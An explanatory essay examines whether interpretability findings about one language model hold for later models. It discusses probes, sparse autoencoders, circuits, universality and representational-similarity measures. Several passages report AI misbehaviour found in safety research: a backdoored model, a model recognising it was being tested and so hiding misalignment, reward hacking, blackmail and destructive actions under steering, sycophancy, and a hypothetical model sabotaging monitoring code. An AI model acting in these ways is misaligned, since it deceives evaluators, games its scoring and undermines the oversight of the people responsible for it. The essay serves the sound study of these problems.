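# Do interpretability findings about one language model hold for its successors?

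## What interpretability finds, and what counts as a later model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the network's layout, the training text and the procedure that adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. They do not choose the resulting computation, and nobody can read it directly from the weights. Interpretability is the research that tries to recover this computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines its mechanistic branch as the study of a model's weights and activations in relation to its behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input.

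Nearly every interpretability finding comes from one model or a handful, and developers replace models within months. Whether a finding holds for a successor, meaning any model that replaces an earlier one, depends on the kind of finding and on how developers made the successor.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total for each token is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write a single layer as two additions:

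h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms each token's vector separately. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can study what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

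For each token, an attention head computes three smaller vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into shares that add up to one. It then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and writes the result into the current token's stream after one more multiplication. Researchers say that the head attends to a token when most of the share falls on it. Much of the early work studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

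### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe amounts to a direction: a line in activation space along which the property varies. Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a deliberately implanted backdoor. The models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The researchers took prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to the question whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, although the prompts behind it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive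 example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Researchers can also use the result of this subtraction as a steering vector, which they multiply by some strength and add to the activations while the model is running. For example, adding the difference between activations on refused and accepted requests can make a model refuse more.

Unlike both of these techniques, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to name the property in advance. Researchers use them because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. One hypothesis is that models pack more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents internally, usually as a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and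 rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Across 100,000 examples, the model rated the right name (here Mary) above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To see which attention heads mattered, the researchers swapped a head's activations for those it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap between the two names' logits fell. They restricted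 each swap to chosen routes through the network, a technique called path patching, and worked backwards from the output. To ablate a component, or switch it off, they replaced its output with an average rather than zero, since later components may rely on the average. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Unexpectedly, when they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over the copying. Ablation can therefore understate what a component normally does.

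Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, grade the evidence that these instruments produce, using refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded there; an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs stronger evidence still. These limits apply even within a single model, so a finding that overreaches on the original may well fail on a successor, possibly because of the overreach rather than any change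 in the model.

### Six kinds of claim about one attention head

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of working. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each component does, or they can start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. Either way, the result pairs a component with a role, and the two differ greatly in how likely they are to carry over to another model. A good test case is the previous-token head, an attention head that attends from each token to the one immediately before it. It is about as simple a mechanism as a transformer contains.

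The first claim is about where a head sits. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found includes two previous-token heads, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists as (2,2) and (4,11), giving the layer and then the head, counting from zero. The head numbers cannot carry over to a model trained from scratch. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of head 2 with those of head 7 in the same layer changes neither the sum nor the model's output. Nothing in training favors one slot over another, and the random starting weights determine which head takes on the job. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) therefore calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary. In his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he imagines a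 paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", numbers 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the small model Pythia-14M. If that model were retrained from another random start, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two numbers. This argument doesn't apply to the layer number, because layers run in order.

A claim about which direction encodes a property has a similar weakness. A previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream, and a probe could in principle recover it. But Barez and colleagues explain that the architecture doesn't favor any particular axes of the stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. There is therefore no more reason to expect a direction's raw coordinates to match between two separately trained models than to expect the head numbers to match.

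The claim about function is that some head attends to the previous token and passes on information about it. This claim includes no slot number or coordinates, so it might hold for any transformer. Knowing the previous token also helps predict the next one, which every language model is trained to do, and Trott considers mechanisms tied to the training objective likely to recur. The claim is still uncertain because an attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, and finding out what the rest of the model does with that information requires an intervention. Single heads also often do several jobs, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so "previous-token head" may be a partial description even in the original model.

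A further question is what algorithm the head uses. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the algorithm in small two-layer models, where each token carries a position embedding, a vector that marks its place in the text. The head uses the current token's position embedding as its query and those of earlier tokens as keys. A match occurs only at the position one step back, and the head copies the identity of the token there. Google's Gemma 7B encodes position differently, by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the token's position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports a previous-token head in Gemma's first layer that relies mostly on the fastest of these rotations. Judged by its attention pattern, this head has the same function as the one in the small models, but it uses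 a different algorithm.

A study can also make a claim about how a mechanism forms. The best-known example concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They depend on previous-token heads. Suppose a text contains A B and later A again. A previous-token head has already stored, at B's position, the information that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head uses that information to find B and raise its logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear abruptly early on, with a visible bump in the training loss, in models of every size with more than one layer. Because such a claim is about training, checking it on a successor requires checkpoints from partway through training, which most developers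 do not release.

Finally, there are claims about the research method itself. To find previous-token heads, Trott gives every head a score:

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head with R near 1 attends almost entirely to the previous token. That this score picks out the right heads is a claim about a procedure, and it can be true of a successor in which every head number has changed. The procedure is cheap to repeat, too: Trott ran his models on a laptop. It does, of course, presuppose a model with attention heads.

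### Kinds of successor

The argument about head numbers assumed a model trained from scratch, but many successors are not trained that way. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. If we treat a predecessor's finished weights as the starting weights of a further-trained model, we can also use this definition to sort successors roughly by their distance from the original.

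| Successor | What developers do | Starting weights | Does "head (2,2)" still pick out the same component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Store the weights at lower precision, or delete some | The original's | Yes, unless the compression removes heads |
| Light fine-tune | Train briefly on a narrow set of examples | The original's | Yes |
| Further post-training stage | Add supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning | The original's | Yes, though its job may have changed |
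| Distilled model | Train a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original's outputs | Random, or another model's | Usually not |
| New release on the same architecture | Keep the layout, change the data or the training recipe | The original's, or random | Only if training continued from the old weights |
| New training run | Start again, perhaps on the same data | Random | No |
| New architecture | Change the layout itself | Usually random | The label may have no counterpart |

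Post-training means any training after the initial stage of next-word prediction. New releases are hard to classify because outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer continued from old weights or started over, and whether a claim about location or direction still holds depends almost entirely on which it did. New architectures also differ in how much they change. Barez and colleagues mention Llama 3, whose attention heads share some of their keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3, which replaces the single MLP block with a set of "experts". Both are still transformers with a residual stream.

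The ordering does not reflect how much behaviour changes. Training again on the same data may shuffle all of a model's internal labels, even if users can hardly tell the new model from the first. A long stage of reinforcement learning may change behaviour a great deal without changing any of the labels.

### Five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the encodings converge too. Trott proposes a finer scheme, with five axes of correspondence for the components of language models. He notes that neuroscientists likewise compare cells across different brains by gene expression, connections, timing and other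 properties.

Two mechanisms correspond in function if they pass the same functional test, for example if knocking out each one damages the same behaviour in its own model. Trott considers this the minimum standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. Different systems can reach the same result by different means, as the previous-token heads of Gemma and the two-layer models do, so agreement on the other axes adds confidence that the two mechanisms are the same.

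Two heads can correspond in absolute or relative position. Heads in layer 6 of a 12-layer model and layer 12 of a 24-layer model are at different absolute depths but the same relative depth, halfway up. Two heads correspond developmentally if they emerge at the same point in training, for example after two billion tokens of text. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form after two to ten billion tokens, and in his own experiment on previous-token heads, he found that their timing was far more regular than their position.

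The relational axis concerns how a mechanism interacts with other components. For example, each induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and a researcher can look for that pairing in any model without knowing the head numbers. Configuration, the last axis, is the most speculative. It would hold if heads with a given function always occupied the same region of weight space, or if a concept always took the same geometric form in the activations. Trott writes in his essay that he knows of no study that has checked this even for induction heads, which are the best-supported case on the other four axes.

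## The case that findings go out of date, and the answers to it

The worry that interpretability findings go out of date is about as old as the study of circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. The third of three claims they called speculative was universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different models. If universality held in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They compared theenterprise to biology in a world where every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on studying cells in general and study only a few important species.

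Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true, allowed for intermediate cases where only some lessons transfer, and thought that circuits research could survive even if the hypothesis failed. They did not mean the remark as an objection to their own work, but it becomes one with only a few more assumptions.

### The objection in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. An interpretability finding describes the particular model in which researchers made it.
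2. Studying a model closely enough to make such a finding takes months.
3. Developers replace the model in about the same time.
4. The replacement differs from the original in the respects that the finding describes.

Therefore, by the time anyone can use the finding, it is no longer true of the model in use.

The first three premises show only that the finding is about an old model, and it would still apply to the new one if both worked in the same way. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which is more plausible for some kinds of finding than for others. After a new training run, the premise is almost certainly true of a finding that identifies a head by its number, but there is little reason to believe it of the finding that some head attends to the previous token.

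The argument that findings go out of date does not appear in two essays where one might expect it, though both contain material relevant to its premises. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object that models are complex systems, like the weather, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the rare cases where the danger often lies. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers six sceptical positions, none of them about obsolescence. They include the views that analysis is overrated and that interpretability has not made AI safer.

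### How quickly replacements arrive

Anthropic released the latest versions of its most powerful models on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives 9 November 2027, exactly a year later, as the earliest date it might retire them. If the other entries follow the same rule, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. In the Opus line alone, it released five versions between 5 February and 22 September, or about one every eight weeks, whereas Olah and colleagues were worrying about models that changed every year.

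Counting product names can overstate how much the models have changed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a finding about the weights of one also applies to the other.

This table gives the dates for one example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which investigated how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions such as desperation and calm, and how these representations affect its behaviour. The release dates again assume the one-year rule, except Sonnet 4.5's, which comes from the date in the model's identifier.

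| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |
| 17 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.6 | 141 |
| 2 April 2026 | The emotion study of Sonnet 4.5 appears | 185 |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 5 | 274 |
| 28 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 5.5 | 364 |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will retire Sonnet 4.5 | 366 |
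| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5 | 427 |

Sonnet 4.6 had been out for six weeks when the study appeared, so Premise 3 holds if "replace" means releasing a newer version. But the study still described a system that people could use, because Sonnet 4.5 stayed available for another eight months. Retirement is more disruptive because, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers then lose access to the model for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, though, so its own staff could in principle go back to the old model.

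Studies vary even more in how long they take. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a far quicker piece of work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, because it recognised them as tests. Researchers made a steering vector from just two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting the vector suppressed the recognition, so they could test for misalignment again. Nanda says that the field's older ambition of near-complete reverse engineering was useless here.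 Premise 2 is thus a fair description of detailed circuit analysis but not of simple steering vectors.

### Convergence

The most direct answer is that premise 4 is false. Developers all train language models to predict text, and much of the text is the same. If that task has only a few good solutions, separately trained models will keep learning them, and a finding will describe a solution that many models share.

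Olah and colleagues had some evidence of this convergence in vision models. They found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, in four architectures. A couple of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places rather than the usual images of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two units can respond to many of the same images and still be different features. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. Researchers have since measured convergence much more systematically, including in language models.

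However much models converge, findings about an old model can recur only for things that the old model did. Nanda points out that even a year earlier, researchers could not have studied empirically how models recognize tests, because models were not capable enough. A periodic table of features compiled from those earlier models might have been entirely accurate and still have lacked the feature that Anthropic needed. Nanda sees the turnover of models as partly good news, because each generation lets researchers run experiments on questions they could previously only speculate about.

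### Methods that outlast findings

Another answer is that particular findings go out of date but the procedures used to reach them do not. The emotion study is a good test of this, because Anthropic used the same kind of vectors on a later model within weeks.

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, averaged again over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text. The method doesn't rely on a head number or coordinate specific to Sonnet 4.5, so researchers can use it on any model that can write stories and whose activations they can access.

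In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that activation of the vectors for desperation and frustration rose when the model failed repeatedly at a task. In one case a tool returned no output, and activation of the "desperate" vector climbed gradually while the model made 847 attempts to get around the fault. In some cases such activations came before reward hacking, where the model exploited a flaw in how its work was scored. Anthropic describes these observations as similar to those for Sonnet 4.5.

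So the method worked on the later model, and part of the finding recurred. Other parts are harder to compare. In Sonnet 4.5, the vector for "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred an activity, and "hostile" had one of −0.74. In Mythos Preview, the highest and lowest correlations were for "awestruck" (0.50) and "indifferent" (−0.61), but the tasks were different. When Anthropic reworded the question to ask which task was most helpful, "desperate" had the highest correlation, at 0.48. Since rewording the question can change the ranking within one model, a difference between two models means little unless the researchers gave both the same questions and tasks.

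Steering results also show the risk of generalising from one model to another. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased reward hacking and blackmail, while steering it towards calm reduced them. *White-Box Interpretability*, third-party notes on the system card, reports that in Mythos Preview positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. These are different behaviours, so the results do not contradict each other. But anyone who had concluded from the first study that negative emotion generally makes Claude misbehave would have guessed wrong about the second model.

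Even if a method carries over, researchers therefore still have to do a new study of each model, and according to premise 2, studies are slow.

### Automation

If machines did the studying, repeating a study could become easy, and premise 2 would fail. This has already happened with some technical work. Mediasat reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. With comparable progress in circuit analysis, a developer could study each new model from scratch before releasing it.

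In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez reviews the tools that existed at the start of 2026. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to. Predictive Concept Decoders, trained on about 100 million tokens of web text, compress a model's activations into 16 concepts and predict its behaviour from those alone, so a person can trace each prediction to the concepts behind it. Activation Oracles, trained on about a million examples, answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Barez also sets out a research agenda for building a system that would go further by finding the cause of an error, choosing a way to correct it and checking for side effects.

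Anthropic has used some automation. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the company trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarise in words the content of the activations at a single token. These summaries can contain fabricated details, so the analysts rely on concepts that appear consistently in the summaries for several positions.

Automation has two difficulties as an answer. First, a decoder is trained to read the activations of a particular model, so whether it works on a successor is itself a question of transfer. Barez notes that Activation Oracles also work on fine-tuned variants of the model they were trained on, which helps with the closest successors but leaves the question open for more distant ones. Second, no tool rejects faulty explanations of features the way Lean rejects faulty proofs. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically generated explanations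 can score well even on random structure. The usual score measures whether a description predicts when a feature will be active, and a description can do that without being right about what the feature does in the model. For now, automation mostly makes this weaker kind of evidence easier to gather.

Trott argues that even if both difficulties were solved, it would still be worth having a theory of generalisation, which states what makes two models alike or different in some respect. He regards having such a theory as a sign of scientific progress as well as a research tool. Fully automated interpretability would also produce huge amounts of data about individual models, and researchers would need concepts to describe where those models are alike and where they differ.

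This reply leaves the practical point largely intact, since a developer who wants to know about one finished model could run the tools and ignore the theory. But the tools require the model's weights, which many people who need answers don't have. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says that outsiders struggle to access the internals of proprietary models. People outside the companies therefore have to draw conclusions about those models from ones they can open. Developers are in a similar position when they plan a model that doesn't exist yet.

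### What an obsolete model can still teach

One can also accept all four premises but deny that they matter. On this view, understanding a complicated system is worthwhile whether or not anyone still uses it, and the understanding may be useful in ways unrelated to that system.

Potts gives the best examples of old findings that were useful because they helped researchers decide what to change in new models. Discovering induction heads led to improvements in H3 and BASED, two later designs that process text differently from a standard transformer. Researchers also studied how transformers kept track of word order, saw the limits of the early schemes and devised better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

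These cases show only that findings that generalise are valuable. Induction heads were useful to the designers of later architectures because they are a general solution to a general problem. A quirk of one model would not have helped those designers. A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that most findings generalise.

Explaining an incident is a better example of knowledge about a single system. Nanda imagines that a model has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. To respond properly, the developer needs a rigorous case about whether the model was confused or acted with bad intent. The answer does not have to hold for any other model, but the developer needs it quickly, which favours simple methods over months of circuit analysis. Potts admits that he has no success story of this sort. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI detected the problem from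 the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use any analysis of circuits or activations.

### Individual models or general laws

These answers reflect a choice about what kind of science interpretability should be. Trott describes the options with two terms from psychology. Idiographic research characterises individual cases, and nomothetic research looks for general laws. For an idiographic researcher, a list of the heads that carry out some task in GPT-2 is a complete result, and the obsolescence argument is at most a complaint about priorities. A nomothetic researcher has to say which other models the result covers and why. Trott believes that most of the field has nomothetic aims, since it talks about universal circuits, although its evidence usually comes from a few models that happened to be available.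 Companies and laboratories built those models for their own purposes, so they are not a representative sample of any population.

Saphra's approach offers a way to avoid premise 1. She and her colleagues trained the same kind of model many times from different random starts and looked for internal structures that varied together with behaviour. She argues that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs, they are probably linked, and researchers can make a much stronger claim than they could from one finished model. Such a finding is about a population of models. She also warns that a structure which looks important may be vestigial. Some image classifiers, for example, develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training. Saphra's method requires many training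 runs, which almost nobody can afford for a frontier model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would look for generality at a higher level than single neurons or circuits. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work "at the level of most invariances", which they take to mean studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that individual parts matter less than their organisation. AI Frontiers published this as a criticism of mechanistic work, but it could also serve as advice on how to make findings last. The advice isn't sufficient, because a pattern across many neurons is still a direction, and its coordinates may change in a new training run. A successor might still represent honesty, for example, along some direction.

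### The evidence that a general claim needs

Whichever level researchers choose, a claim about models in general needs more support than a claim about one. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers provide this support by stating exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results.

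Joshi and colleagues also reply to Nanda, whose team now judges its research by success on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations consistent with success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. Their example is a set of probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

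Joshi and colleagues use transportability, the part of causal inference that deals with when an effect measured in one population will hold in another, to move from one setting to another. They apply it to new prompts and data, not to new models. A successor is a bigger change, but the same reasoning extends to it. Researchers would have to list what the developer altered, such as the starting weights, the data or the post-training, and give reasons to think the effect does not depend on those things.

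How much of a representation has to stay the same between models also depends on how the finding is used. According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe that gives a yes-or-no classification needs the representation to be the same only up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), because linearly separable classes stay separable under such a transformation. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a stored fact requires the individual elements. If this is right, the findings behind probes should survive more kinds of change than the findings behind edits, although researchers would still have to refit the probe whenever the coordinates changed.

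Their analysis of autoencoders points to a way in which a finding can seem to expire when the model has not changed. Write r for the step from activations x to dictionary entries and q for the step back, so that the reconstruction error is ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any invertible transformation a, apply its inverse after r, and apply a itself before q:

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

Two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations with identical error even though their entries differ, and one may mix concepts that the other keeps separate. Penalizing the use of many entries rules out some dictionaries, but several sparse ones can still do about equally well. Two dictionaries trained on the same model may therefore disagree. Before concluding that a successor has lost a feature, researchers would need to know how often that feature goes missing when they train a second dictionary on the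 original model.

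## Measuring whether different models represent things alike

Convergence is the most direct answer to the objection that findings go out of date. To test it, researchers have to compare models whose activations have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. They usually compare relations among inputs instead of the activations themselves. They give both models the same n inputs, take one activation vector per input from each model, and calculate how similar every pair of inputs is within each model. If f(x) is the vector for input x, the table of similarities, called a kernel, has the entries

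K(i,j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Rotating the whole activation space changes the coordinates but not these products. Two kernels can therefore match even if no direction in one model lines up with the same direction in the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Training data are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the world behind them.

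Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to get close to it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, which should keep large models from using their spare capacity to differ in complicated ways. If all this is right and models keep getting larger and more general, interpretability findings should carry over better with each generation.

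They also proved convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

so two observations are similar to the extent that one makes the other more likely. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for images and captions, and so would the kernels. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, and most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a different task.

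Huh and colleagues drew their evidence largely from vision. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how closely an image's nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the events behind the data are not a representation, so it is unclear what representations are supposed to be converging to.

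### Global and local measures

Global measures use all the similarities at once. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the activations of the two models in matrices X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if we rotate either model's activations or multiply them all by one number. Two other global measures are representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two models' distances between inputs, and Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after the best possible rotation.

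Local measures use only each input's closest neighbours. Let A(i) and B(i) be the sets of the k inputs nearest to input i in the two models. The neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose that two models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | bread | cheese | hammer | saw |
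|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

In both models, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog", of "bread" is "cheese" and of "hammer" is "saw", so the overlap is 1 with k = 1. But "bread" is 10 units from "cat" in model A and 20 in model B. After we subtract the mean position, 10.5, the products of each word's two positions add up to 201.5, and the squares add up to 401.5 in each model. CKA is therefore (201.5 / 401.5)², or about 0.25. With k = 2, the overlap falls to 0.5 because every word's second neighbour differs between the models.

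Two representations can also be similar overall but differ among nearest neighbours. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) simulated 20 points in five groups, then shuffled the points within each group while keeping the groups in place. The correlation between distances before and after the shuffle was 0.93 overall but −0.16 among nearest neighbours.

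A score also means little unless we compare it with chance. If we randomly reassigned the words in model B, CKA and the overlap with k = 1 would both still average 0.2. The CKA of 0.25 is therefore barely above chance, while the overlap of 1 is far above it.

### How size inflates the scores

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance levels depend on the size of the models. One cause is width, the number of dimensions d in the activations. Even if two models' activations are independent random numbers, the expected numerator of CKA is not zero, and the chance level grows roughly as d/n, where n is the number of inputs. The original Platonic comparison used 1,024 images with captions, and its widest models had about eight times that many dimensions. The chance level for neighbour overlap does not depend on width. It is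 k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, which is about 0.01 for the Platonic comparison.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the best score again, and repeat this many times. They then take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

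corrected score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A score no better than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no alignment after correction. They concluded that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that matched in all their distances would also match in their neighbours.

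### Neighbours, trees and distances

Even the local result depends on the size of each neighbourhood relative to the pool of inputs. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, each neighbourhood covers about 1% of the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 but enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, an input may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large pool, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the pool, the overlap stayed stable, so they concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

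In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. You and colleagues therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that each pair of models had in common. This overlap generally rose with model size, and it remained above chance for all 204 pairs after correction. When they reduced the credit for links whose lengths differed between the models, the global score dropped to 35% of its original value, and to under 6% when they made the requirement ten times stricter. The local score dropped almost as fast. In their view, models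 share which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but mostly not the distances between them.

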